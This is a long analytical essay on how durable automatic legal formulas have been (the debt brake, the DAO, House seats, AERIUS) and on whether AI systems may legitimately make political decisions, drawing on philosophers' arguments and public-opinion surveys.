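Nobody can measure potential output, even afterwards. Economists often revise their estimates of it and tend to lower them during a recession, so the government has to save money when doing so harms the economy most. The Bundesbank's *Sound public finances, stronger investment* (2025) proposes changing the cyclical adjustment and adding reserves to avoid such abrupt cuts. A government also has a motive to prefer a high estimate. Germany's spending plan under the European Union's separate borrowing rules assumed that potential output would grow by 0.9 per cent a year, which the Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2025) criticised as implausibly high.

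Before Germany loosened its debt brake, parliament used the rule's emergency clause in the pandemic and again for 2023. In November 2023, the Constitutional Court refused to let the government move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. Congress had used similar manoeuvres for years to get round its deficit targets, but the German court blocked this one. Politicians who wanted to borrow more now had to amend the constitution, and the governing coalition broke up a year later in a dispute over the budget.

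Germany amended its debt brake in March 2025, sixteen years after adopting it. Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection had made rearmament urgent, and the country's railways and bridges were in poor condition. The amendment exempted most defence spending from the borrowing limit, created a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects that was also exempt, and let the states borrow a little. The limit still depended on an estimate of potential output, but it now applied to a much smaller part of the government's borrowing.

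After Germany's election, the outgoing parliament met again and voted on the amendment before the new one could sit, because parties outside the political centre would have more than a third of the new seats, enough to block it. The two-thirds requirement had protected the debt brake for years, and it would now help to protect the exemptions, since restoring the old limit would also take two-thirds.

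Some commitment would remain under the Bundesbank's *Outlook for public finances based on the three-stage approach*. Germany would gradually pay for more of its defence from current revenue, and a reformed debt brake would limit borrowing again after a transition that could last until 2035.

### Code that had no amendment procedure

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of who owns its currency, ether, and run programs that can move the currency. Nobody can change a published program unless the program itself provides a way. In the spring of 2016 thousands of people put ether into the DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", an investment fund that was one of these programs. Its investors would vote on what to buy, and the code would carry out their decisions. Under the fund's terms, the code overrode any description of it in words.

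The code had a mistake. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the ether first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. On 17 June an attacker used a second program that started another withdrawal between these two steps. If the balance was 100, the fund paid 100, then paid 100 again because the balance was still 100, and so on. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

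It is hard to say what was wrong with the withdrawals under the fund's own terms, because the code had allowed every one. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the ether as a legitimate reward. Most people on the network called the withdrawals theft. They had a few weeks to respond because the program held the ether in a separate account before the attacker could spend it. On 20 July, 33 days after the attack, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could get refunds.

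They changed the record of who owned what, which the fund's code had produced, but left the code itself alone. The DAO was a private fund rather than a law, but its founders had done more than any legislature to remove ways of amending it, and it was overridden faster than any of the laws.

A minority refused the new software because they thought a promise to follow code was worthless if people could reverse the outcome. They kept the old record running as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether. Each side could use its own record, whereas people in a country who disagree over a tax law can't each follow their own version of it.

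### Seats in the House of Representatives

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide House seats among the states by population, which the government counts every ten years. Congress failed to do this after the 1920 census. People had moved to the cities, and members from rural states, which stood to lose seats, helped block every reapportionment bill for the rest of the decade.

In 1929 Congress passed a law to prevent another deadlock over House seats. After each census, officials calculate how many of the 435 seats each state should have, the president reports the result, and it takes effect without a vote. The procedure is still in use.

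Under the present formula, every state first gets one seat. The formula then assigns the remaining 385 one at a time, each to the state with the highest priority:

priority = population ÷ √(n × (n + 1))

Here n is the number of seats the state already has. Suppose a state with 3,000,000 people has three seats and a state with 1,250,000 people has one. Their priorities are about 866,000 and 884,000, so the smaller state gets the next seat. An older formula divides the population by n + ½ instead. The priorities are then about 857,000 and 833,000, so the larger state gets the seat. Both formulas are meant to make representation equal, but they use different measures of inequality.

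After the census of 1940, this difference affected one seat. The older formula, which would have applied automatically, gave the seat to Michigan, while the present one gave it to Arkansas, where Democrats expected to win it. In 1941 Congress adopted the present formula almost entirely along party lines. Congress has therefore overridden even the most durable of these laws once, though the change affected only one seat.

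Since then, most disputes have been about the count. States have sued over how to count soldiers abroad and how to estimate the number of people in households that didn't answer, because either could decide which state got the last seat. In 2020 President Trump ordered officials to leave undocumented immigrants out of the calculation, but he left office before they had finished.

The law has lasted partly because a later Congress would find it hard to agree on anything else. Because the size of the House is fixed, a state can gain a seat only if another state loses one. After the 2020 census, seven states lost a seat, six gained at least one, and 37 kept what they had. New York would have kept the seat it lost if the census had counted 89 more people there. But a bill to restore that seat would have needed votes from states with nothing to gain from it, and whichever state stood to lose a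 seat instead would have opposed it.

The formula also needs little updating, because the census measures the population that the seats are supposed to follow, and the results are corrected every ten years. Congress has kept this procedure going but has left the size of the House, which is a political choice, at 435 members, apart from a few years when Alaska and Hawaii joined. The average number of people per member has meanwhile grown from roughly 210,000 after the 1910 census to about 760,000.

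### A calculator that changes its answer

The Netherlands still ties its nitrogen rules to a computer model, which it regularly updates. Nitrogen from farms, traffic and building sites settles on Dutch heaths and dunes and damages the plants there. European law protects many of these places, so anyone who wants to expand a farm or build a road has to show how much nitrogen the project would add. Dutch rules require applicants to calculate this with AERIUS, a program that the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment maintains and usually updates every year.

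The program became much more important in May 2019, when the country's highest administrative court rejected a scheme that had granted permits based on nitrogen reductions expected later. Whether a project could go ahead then began to depend on very small results. For years a project generally needed no nature permit if AERIUS returned 0.00 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, rounded to two decimals. A farmer could build a barn that added 0.004 moles without a permit, but had to apply for one if the barn added 0.006. The cutoff of 0.005 moles is about 0.07 grams of nitrogen a year over 10,000 square metres.

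With a threshold this low, a modest correction to the model can move someone across it. If new measurements showed that a type of barn emitted 50% more than engineers had thought, the first farmer's result would rise from 0.004 to 0.006 even if the herd had not grown.

One change of method made the calculator stricter on roads and more lenient on farms. It used to ignore nitrogen from road traffic more than 5 kilometres from the road, but it followed nitrogen from farms across the whole country. In 2020 an expert committee criticised this difference and found the calculator unsuitable for deciding on permits. Since 2022 the same limit of 25 kilometres has applied to every source. As a result, a motorway 10 kilometres from a protected heath began to count and a farm 30 kilometres away stopped counting, although the law's aim and the condition of the heath had not changed.

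A legislature can't avoid such choices by leaving the model alone, since the old version treated roads and farms differently even though the source makes no difference to the plants. But it can decide who makes them. Ministers set the 25-kilometre limit on scientific advice, and in 2025 the government planned to raise the threshold 200-fold, from 0.005 to 1 mole. AERIUS treats both as settings in the same calculation, although how far scientists can trace a particle is mostly a technical question and how much damage to accept for the sake of farms and houses is a political one.

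### Why some commitments lasted longer

| Case | What gave way | Who lost under the rule | What a change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit targets | Targets within 2 years, the system within 5 | Most programmes at once | A majority in Congress and the president's signature |
| Doctors' fees | Results from 2003, the formula in 2015 | All Medicare doctors at once | The same |
| Debt brake | Main limits after 16 years | Defence, infrastructure, the states | Two-thirds of both chambers |
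| The DAO | The result, 33 days after the attack | All its investors at once | Most operators adopting new software |
| House seats | One seat in 1941 | A few states each decade | A majority in Congress and the president's signature |
| AERIUS | The model, usually every year | Applicants near the threshold | A new version or a new regulation |

The legal difficulty of changing a rule only partly explains how long it lasted. Congress could change the law on House seats as easily as the one on doctors' fees, yet it left the House law almost untouched and overrode the fee law 17 times. There was no lawful way to amend the DAO, but people reversed its result in about a month. Germany's requirement of a two-thirds majority to amend the debt brake probably did make it last years longer, but a court that blocked evasion also helped.

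Visible losers matter, but New York's lost seat shows that visibility isn't enough. The losers also need allies, or at least no organised opponents. A cut in fees hurts every Medicare doctor on the same day and frightens their patients, while the saving is spread over taxpayers who will hardly notice it. In the DAO, thousands of investors lost money to one attacker. A state that loses a seat, however, is opposed by the state that gained it.

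Overriding a formula can also cost less than repealing it. Freezing doctors' fees for a few months was cheap, while replacing the formula looked very expensive, so Congress kept choosing the freeze. The formula was entrenched in practice for more than a decade, but it had little direct control over what doctors received. A researcher who looked only at the statutes would have counted it as a success until its repeal in 2015.

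Agreement on the aim seems to matter most when it extends to who should lose out. Nearly everybody in Congress said they wanted a smaller deficit, but they disagreed about whose programmes should shrink, and the Act postponed that argument until the cuts were due. This added a dispute over who should lose out to the problem of time inconsistency. For House seats, the constitution had settled the main principle long before 1929, and the formula only determined how to round. In 1940 the choice between two formulas moved one seat out of 435.

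### What six cases can show

We can't tell from these cases how often such laws fail. They are well known largely because something dramatic happened to most of them, and historians seldom write about formulas that work without trouble. American Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and most people who receive them have no reason to think about the formula. A random sample of statutory formulas would probably include many more that survived.

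Six cases are too few to separate the possible causes. With House seats, the losers are scattered, the principle is shared and the stakes are small, and any of these could explain why the law lasted. The deficit targets, the doctors' fees and the debt brake all concern public money, which may be hard to govern by fixed rules.

Even so, a single case can refute a general claim. The House seats show that politicians don't always override an automatic result they dislike, and the DAO shows that removing every amendment procedure doesn't guarantee a final result. All six cases fit Fagan's first claim, that full pre-commitment is impossible, because people changed the rule, the model or the result in each.

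None of the six cases used a program that learns, and where a result was overturned, the people it hurt could see what they had lost. Doctors knew the previous year's fees, and the DAO's investors could see their ether being withdrawn. A driver who pays 8 because a learning program happened to settle on that price instead of 7 has nothing to compare it with. A law that relies on such a program could last longer than the deficit targets did because the people who lose by it cannot tell.

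## Whether a machine may rightly make political decisions

A city might let a learning program set its congestion charge for forty years and have quiet streets the whole time. A driver could still ask what gave the program the right to charge her. Fagan's second claim, that public resistance will keep AI in an assisting role, is a prediction about how people will behave. It leaves open whether they would be right to resist, and that question is hardest to answer if the machine's decisions are good.

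### Input, throughput and output

Robbers and governments can both make people pay. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, names two things a government needs besides power: authority and legitimacy. A government has authority if its commands can give people a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy if it may rightly enforce those commands because of how it arrived at them.

Political scientists more often study whether people accept a government as legitimate. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes three possible grounds for accepting it:

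- **Input legitimacy** comes from having a say. Residents elected the council that passed the congestion charge, and they can vote it out.
- **Throughput legitimacy** comes from how officials make and apply the rules. The council might hear objections, publish its method and treat all drivers alike.
- **Output legitimacy** comes from results, such as lighter traffic and buses that run on time.

A program that sets the charge could have very high output legitimacy. Its throughput legitimacy would depend on how openly the city ran it, and its only input legitimacy would come from the council's original vote and the power to repeal it.

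Engel tested in a laboratory how much people value having a say. Participants, mostly students, earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it as a tax, which went to one of ten organisations. The organisation was normally picked at random, but participants could pay a little to have it chosen by vote. The more influence a voting system gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. However, most also expected, correctly, that others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they liked. If that is true outside the laboratory, a machine that reliably produced good results would give people much of what they want from voting.

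### The case for a technocracy of AI

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI could rightly make policy. A technocracy gives power to technical experts. In his version, citizens or their representatives still choose society's goals, and the experts, here machines, decide how to reach them. The argument has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are.
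2. It should adopt the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including some complex social and economic questions.

It follows, at least provisionally, that society should let AI make policy in those areas. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this, and he calls his paper void until some AI can. His best evidence that one might is an "AI Economist", a program whose taxes raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy.

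To set aside doubts about the technology, he imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box". People give the box their goals, and it returns policies that do much better than those of human experts in rigorous tests. Nobody can work out how it does this. He then considers five objections to using it:

| Objection | Sætra's answer |
|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics to be satisfied | Few people take part now, and everyone could still debate values |
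| A government without participation is not legitimate | Citizens would have an equal say over goals, and equally little over the means |
| Machines should not make moral decisions | That would also rule out driverless cars and AI that assesses loans; humans can take the moral responsibility |
| Nobody can understand the decisions | People can judge them by their results, as politicians do with advice from economists |
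| Nobody is accountable | The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could supervise the machine |

The answer about driverless cars doesn't settle the question, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian affects somebody's wellbeing but doesn't choose between groups of citizens who want different laws. Someone could accept automatic brakes and still object to a machine that decides who pays for a road.

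Sætra's answer about participation is stronger. A resident may find it easier to say whether she cares more about clean air or cheap driving than to follow a debate about tariffs. Sætra cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people affected by a food donation service helped design the algorithm that ran it. The service became more efficient, and people thought its decisions were fairer. He would require democratic control of society's values, human supervision, and a backup in case the machine fails or people want to use it less. The pandemic showed the need for such safeguards, because many models trained on normal behaviour performed poorly when behaviour changed.

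These conditions make his proposal much less extreme than it sounds, and he has since become more cautious. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says every democracy contains some technocracy, but "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

### Good results that nobody can explain

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that a government can lose legitimacy even while its decisions improve. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in public decisions. Officials may still hold every post. His argument runs:

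1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens legitimacy.

He supports the first premise by arguing that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately treat a witness cruelly whenever that made the verdict more accurate. If only procedures mattered, a court that treated everyone with respect would be legitimate even if its decisions clearly did harm.

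The second premise concerns opacity rather than secrecy, because people could be unable to follow a program even if a government published every line of it. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, instead of keeping books together. The warehouse runs more efficiently and the workers know the purpose of this arrangement, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm directs them.

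Danaher thinks citizens must know a system's purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders, and be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every detail. Trade secrets make this difficult, as do rules that a program has learned and its programmers can't explain. Public bodies also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so understanding one of them may not be enough.

This requirement seems too strict for the congestion charge. A driver who doesn't know why the program chose 8 instead of 7 can still count the cars and see whether the charge keeps traffic at 800. The requirement is more convincing when a program picks out one person for a tax audit, because she can't show that it made a mistake unless she knows what it considered. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* similarly argues that opacity removes legitimacy only by causing violations of people's rights and of duties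 towards them.

Sætra answers that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, so an opaque machine that gets better results would still be an improvement. Danaher regards our present deference to experts as a compromise that we should escape if we can. Relying on experts also differs in practice from relying on the magical box, because a politician who distrusts one economist can ask another to check the work, while nobody could check the box's work. People could look at its results, but not at what would have happened under the policies it rejected.

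Danaher doubts that human review would be an effective remedy. If nobody can interpret the program, reviewers have little to assess, and if only specialists can, power passes to them. Reviewers may also approve almost everything. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* mentions Polish clerks who questioned fewer than 1 per cent of an AI's recommendations.

Even so, Danaher doesn't want governments to abandon these systems. An understaffed tax office can catch more evasion with an algorithm, and a carefully designed one may be less biased than an official. He sees a trade-off between these benefits and the loss of understanding.

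### Knowing best and being in charge

Danaher modelled his argument on Estlund's objection to epistocracy, which means rule by those who know most. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) gives the case for epistocracy like this:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

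Many democrats deny the first step or the second. Estlund rejects the third, the inference from knowledge to power, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows more than her patient about his illness, but she may operate because he agreed to it. Most people have never agreed to be governed, so a government needs some other justification.

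Estlund thinks this justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He leaves out the views of people who are, say, crazy or vicious, but includes many that are simply mistaken. Even if the pope knows God's will, a government shouldn't force atheists to follow Catholic doctrine, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

Estlund also believes that the quality of decisions matters. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a government could replace elections with coin tosses. Voters would still be equal, because none of them could change the outcome. Hardly anyone would accept this, and Estlund infers that we expect voters to decide at least somewhat better than a coin. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer.

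Anyone who bases a machine's authority on its results has to explain why people should obey it when it is wrong. If a driver must pay 8 only because 8 is the correct price, she can refuse whenever she thinks the machine is wrong. Its defenders could reply that its overall record binds her, as a jury's does, but then everyone must be able to recognise that record as good. That is fairly easy if the machine's job is to keep traffic at 800, and much harder if it has to balance clean air against shopkeepers' incomes.

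The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed and added that a boss can be legitimate, but he denied that knowing best is enough to make a boss legitimate. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that knowing best is still a better reason to be in charge than being more numerous, and that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability is close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund's argument doesn't rule out machines in principle, but a machine would need a claim to expertise that reasonable people could generally accept.

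Estlund, quoted by Landa and Pevnick (2019), also objects that epistocracy permanently subjects some people to the rule of certain others, whereas majority rule does not. Landa and Pevnick reply that representative democracy isn't free of this problem either. Even if a machine ruled everyone equally, citizens might still be ruled by a particular group, because, as Sætra admits, putting AI in power also gives power to the companies and individuals that make it.

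### The age of criminal responsibility

Ford would keep machines out much earlier, by separating mechanism (the tools) from policy (the choice of what to do with them). *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* allows a program to identify houses and roads in an aerial photograph but not to suggest which neighbourhoods the police should watch. Ford argues that citizens need laws whose reasons they can understand and contest, and that a ruler who isn't one of the governed will eventually stop serving their interests. Ford also objects that a program that learns from past decisions repeats their prejudices and treats the past as a guide to how people should live.

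He doesn't think an AI that could explain its rules would solve this. Many sets of rules might fit the same data, and he expects the program to select the set that most closely reproduces past mistakes. People who argue with each other make new mistakes, but they sometimes discover a better principle.

The objection about the past has less force against a program that predicts consequences, since it might recommend something no government has tried. A harder test for Ford is a model of that kind, with a long record of accurate forecasts that nobody disputes. Suppose a parliament asks it to set the age of criminal responsibility, below which a court can't convict a child. In this invented example, the model predicts:

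| Minimum age | Convictions of children under 14, per year | Serious assaults by children under 14, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 100 |
| 12 | 600 | 110 |
| 14 | 0 | 150 |

Citizens agree on the effects of raising the age of criminal responsibility, but they disagree about how many children must be spared a conviction to justify one more assault. Raising the age from 10 to 12 spares 300 children and leads to 10 more assaults, or 30 children spared for each extra assault. Raising it from 12 to 14 spares only 15 for each extra assault. Someone who would accept one more assault to spare at least 10 children will choose 14. Someone whose minimum is 20 will choose 12, and someone whose minimum is 40 will keep the age at 10.

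A more accurate model wouldn't help them, because none of them doubts the forecast. If parliament tells the model to use 20, it will return 12, but by then the model has only arithmetic left to do. Other citizens wouldn't name a number. One may believe that it is wrong to convict a child who doesn't understand what a trial is, whatever the effect on crime, while another believes that every victim deserves a verdict.

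The parliament could instead fit a model to people's moral judgements. Sætra mentions the Moral Machine, a project that asked people around the world how machines should act in moral dilemmas. Suppose such a model correctly predicts that 55 per cent of citizens would choose 12. That would be an excellent opinion poll, but the other 45 per cent would lose the chance to change anyone's mind before the decision.

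Parliament could not avoid the choice by asking a language model either, because its choice of supplier might settle how much mercy counts. Engel reports an experiment that put three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several to four language models, and compared their answers with people's. When saving the group required only pulling a lever, all four models chose to pull it more often than people did. In the other two dilemmas, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models were quite willing.

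Ford's division between mechanism and policy survives this test, but the question involves both, since predicting 110 assaults is mechanism and deciding how many convictions are justified to prevent one assault is policy. His ban on AI recommendations would go too far if it also covered the table, because without the table citizens would have to vote on guesses. The table isn't neutral, however, because it omits what becomes of the convicted children by the age of thirty, and a column about that might change some votes.

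### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed "futarchy", a form of government based on much the same division. His paper *Futarchy* sums it up as "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when the betting market clearly estimates that it would increase welfare. A market isn't an AI system, but here too a number would determine which policy became law.

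For simplicity, suppose the country's whole measure of welfare consists of the two numbers in the table. A decision on the age of criminal responsibility could then go like this:

1. Parliament defines the harm to keep as low as possible. Each conviction counts as 1 and each serious assault as 20.
2. Somebody proposes raising the age from 10 to 12.
3. Traders bet on next year's total harm. Some bets count only if the proposal passes and others only if it fails. The organisers cancel the bets whose condition isn't met.
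4. If the traders agree with the model, they expect 600 + 20 × 110 = 2,800 if the proposal passes, and 900 + 20 × 100 = 2,900 if it fails.
5. Because 2,800 is lower, the proposal becomes law.

A further proposal to raise the age to 14 would fail because the expected harm is 3,000. If parliament had instead counted each assault as 10, an age of 14 would have had the lowest total, 1,500.

Hanson believes that many countries are poor because they adopted harmful policies even though somebody knew better at the time. He wouldn't put the experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. In a market, anyone can bet, and uninformed people lose money until they stop. He points out that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, and that betting markets predicted Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's official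 forecasts did. These results are impressive, but they concern events that everyone can soon check and whose definition nobody disputes.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated easily, and the example supports him. A member of parliament who wants the age to be 14 can see from the table that a weight of 10 gives that result. She will vote for 10 even if she thinks an assault should count for more. The vote on values then becomes a less open vote on the policy.

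Some values also concern the policy itself rather than its results. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs* allows the measure to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so it could reflect a citizen's belief that convicting a child is wrong. But if parliament subtracts a million from the measure for each conviction of a child under 14, it has already chosen the minimum age, and the traders have almost nothing left to estimate. The paper would let courts strike down some changes to the measure's definition. Judges might then have to decide whether such a clause expressed a value or a policy.

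People also discover what they value by considering particular choices. A voter may accept a weight of 20 in the abstract, then reject it when she realises that it could put a twelve-year-old neighbour on trial. With a real measure of national welfare, she would have to set weights for mercy, clean air and jobs without knowing which of a thousand later laws each weight would determine.

Separating values from beliefs works best when people share an aim and can measure it, for instance when a city chooses between two junction designs to reduce road deaths. For other questions, *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a better arrangement. Its program, tested on public health spending in Thailand, shows people the trade-offs between competing values so that they can discuss them, rather than combining the values into one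 number. A similar program for criminal responsibility would show the trade-offs and leave the choice to parliament.

### Helping individuals instead of automating authority

Schneier and Sanders take a middle position that depends on who uses the AI. They argue that democracies should use it to spread power, by strengthening individuals instead of automating a central authority's decisions. They are open to judges each choosing their own AI tools, but worry about one large company's product taking over the courts.

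They make the same distinction for legislators. A member of parliament could use an AI under her own control to turn her principles into a bill, and they may prefer this to her relying on lobbyists. If members mainly use AI to write down what party leaders want, they hand their power to those leaders. In the example of criminal responsibility, each member could question a different model about the table and ask for the missing column. That would be much better than one ministry's model returning "12", partly because somebody would be more likely to notice a mistake.

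Danaher considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant and has three doubts. Companies and governments would gain more than individuals because they control the large datasets. Most people couldn't build an assistant, so they would depend on whoever did. And having an assistant doesn't guarantee that people will think for themselves. When humans teamed up with computers to play chess, top-ranked players could hurt their team because they overruled the computer too often.

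The last doubt is the most serious for Schneier and Sanders. Suppose 200 members of parliament each freely choose an assistant, 150 of them choose the same one, and nearly all of those 150 follow its advice on the age of criminal responsibility. One model's advice has then decided the vote, even though no central authority has automated anything. Their principle therefore requires some variety among the assistants and members who sometimes disagree with their own assistant.

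### The premise each side must defend

These positions have more in common than they first seem to. Sætra wants humans to choose society's values, and Danaher accepts that an opaque system may be worth its cost. Each position still depends on a premise that an opponent can reasonably doubt:

| Position | What its defenders must show |
|---|---|
| Sætra: AI may make policy for goals that people set | People can state their goals fully enough before they see the policies |
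| Danaher: opaque decisions lose legitimacy | Citizens need to understand public decisions better than they understand those of experts today |
| Estlund: knowing best doesn't confer authority | Reasonable people could reject rule by experts but not rule by majority |
| Ford: AI belongs in mechanism only | Officials can use AI's forecasts without letting it steer their choices |
| Hanson: vote on values, bet on beliefs | One measure can express people's values without settling the policies in advance |
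| Schneier and Sanders: AI should strengthen individuals | People who use AI will go on making up their own minds |

Sætra's premise looks weak for the age of criminal responsibility, because many citizens wouldn't know whether they wanted 10, 20 or 40 until they had seen the table. It is much stronger for a congestion charge. A council can vote on the target of 800 cars, the maximum price and who pays, and drivers can check the result by counting cars. A machine may then rightly set the price, as long as the council can take back that power.

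A survey can show whether people would give up their say in political decisions in return for better results, but it can't settle Estlund's premise, because the premise is about what reasonable people could reject and a survey only measures what people accept.

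## What people say they would accept

In 2021 a university announced that half of Europeans wanted to replace their members of parliament with robots. In a 2026 international survey, fewer than 4 per cent of respondents wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. The surveys reached different people and asked very different questions. Someone can be fed up with politicians, or impressed by a chatbot, without wanting a machine to govern.

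### Four attitudes

A driver who pays the congestion charge may think that the councillors favour their friends. She relies on the chatbot on her phone and would happily let it explain what a new tariff will cost her, but she would be furious if it set the tariff.

She distrusts politicians, trusts the chatbot, and is willing to be helped by it, but she is not willing to be ruled by it. These views are consistent. If a pollster asked only whether she trusted the chatbot more than the council, she would say yes, and a newspaper might report that she wanted AI to run the city.

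The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, has asked about all four. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about a thousand people from around the world answer questions online, explain their answers and vote on each other's explanations. The first two figures below are from Round 4, in 2025, and appear in Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The last two are from Round 9, in 2026, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

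| Attitude | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of politicians | They trust elected officials to act in their best interests | 28% |
| Trust in a tool | They trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | 58% |
| Willingness to be helped | They would most like an AI to help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Willingness to be ruled | They would most like an AI to decide on their behalf | 3.7% |

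These people don't represent the world's population. The project recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In Round 9, 67 per cent were under 35, and participants were more urban and more used to digital technology than most people. A sample with more pensioners and villagers might trust chatbots much less.

Researchers often confuse these attitudes too. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that "trust", "attitude" and "acceptance" were often used interchangeably, although the terms mean different things. The average paper used the word "trust" more than 100 times, but only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

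### Dissatisfaction with politicians

The early European headlines probably had a lot to do with distrust of politicians. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) describes a survey in eight countries. The share in favor was about one in three in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. The survey report used milder words than the headline. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, quote it as finding that 25 per cent were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, which doesn't necessarily mean that they all preferred AI to politicians.

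Diego Rubio, who directed the centre that ran the survey, thought the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. In the same survey, 70 per cent wanted politicians to restrict automation, even if this slowed technological progress. IE University called the combination a "strange paradox". The two results are easier to reconcile if many people used the question about AI to complain about their government.

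Two years later, IE University reported that 51 per cent of Europeans, but only 31 per cent of Britons, supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. This was the survey behind the headline about robots. Giving an algorithm some seats is a much smaller change than replacing every member. If an algorithm held 10 seats in a parliament of 100, the human members could outvote it 90 to 10 when they agreed, and it would decide the result only when they were closely divided, for example 46 to 44.

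The two surveys asked different questions in different sets of countries, so the apparent doubling of support between them may owe more to the new question than to the pandemic and its year of lockdowns. British support hardly changed, from about one in three in 2019 to 31 per cent in 2021, but Britain went from above the European average to 20 points below it.

The 2021 survey also found that a third of Europeans would prefer an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a visa to work abroad. Fewer people favoured this than favoured giving an algorithm seats in parliament. One would expect the opposite if people mainly wanted a machine's judgement, because visa officials mostly apply existing rules, while parliament makes them. Perhaps people disliked members of parliament more than they disliked civil servants. The wording may also explain part of the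 difference, since "preferring" an algorithm is a stronger position than "supporting" giving it some seats.

Distrust of politicians can also make people want more influence for themselves. In Round 9 of the Global Dialogues, 48.7 per cent said that a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Slachmuijlder cites an OECD survey in which trust in government was 69 per cent among people who felt they had a voice in what it does, and 22 per cent among those who felt they had none. A council that gave its decisions to a machine because residents distrusted councillors might therefore make the problem worse.

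### Trust in a chatbot

The figure of 58 per cent has caused confusion because the Collective Intelligence Project has used it for two different claims. According to Slachmuijlder, 58 per cent of participants in Round 4 trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives. But the project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than their local elected representatives.

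The second claim, that 58 per cent thought AI could govern better than politicians, is probably a mistake. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37 per cent for better decisions and 56.6 per cent for trust in chatbots. In Round 9, 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions. The higher figure therefore seems to measure trust in chatbots, and those who thought AI could govern better were probably a large minority rather than a majority.

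Even as a measure of trust, the figure is often reported in a way that the two percentages from Round 4 don't support. According to the project's annual index, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives. Suppose 58 people out of 100 trust their chatbot and 28 trust elected officials. The number who trust the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30, if all 28 also trust their chatbot, to 58, if nobody trusts both. Some of those who trust both may trust the chatbot more, but the two percentages don't show how many.

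A person's trust in her chatbot also may not extend to a machine that governs her. Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher quoted in CleanTechnica, points out that chatbots are always available and focus entirely on one user, whereas politicians often seem distant and self-interested. A model that sets the congestion charge can't focus entirely on one driver, because it has to balance her interests against those of residents, and some people will lose whatever it does.

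One question in the project's survey comes closer to this situation, asking who would weigh a person's interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life. Almost 40 per cent chose an AI system and about 31 per cent chose a person. This is a sign of confidence in AI's fairness, but many people would probably be less confident if they knew that the AI had to weigh their interests against a neighbour's.

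People also trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. Agnew reports that 34.6 per cent trusted AI companies, over 20 points fewer than trusted chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports the same pattern in three rounds. A city that wanted a model for its congestion charge would have to buy it from a company or build it, so drivers would have to trust the company or the city rather than a chatbot they know.

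### Help with a decision

People are much more willing to let AI help them, although this depends on what the help consists of. In Round 9, 77.2 per cent said that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a community decision would mean for their household, would make them more likely to take part. People also chose AI help more often than human help in four areas of public life:

| Decision | Would want AI's help | Would want a human's help |
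|---|---|---|
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Spending local taxes | 47.8% | 28.0% |
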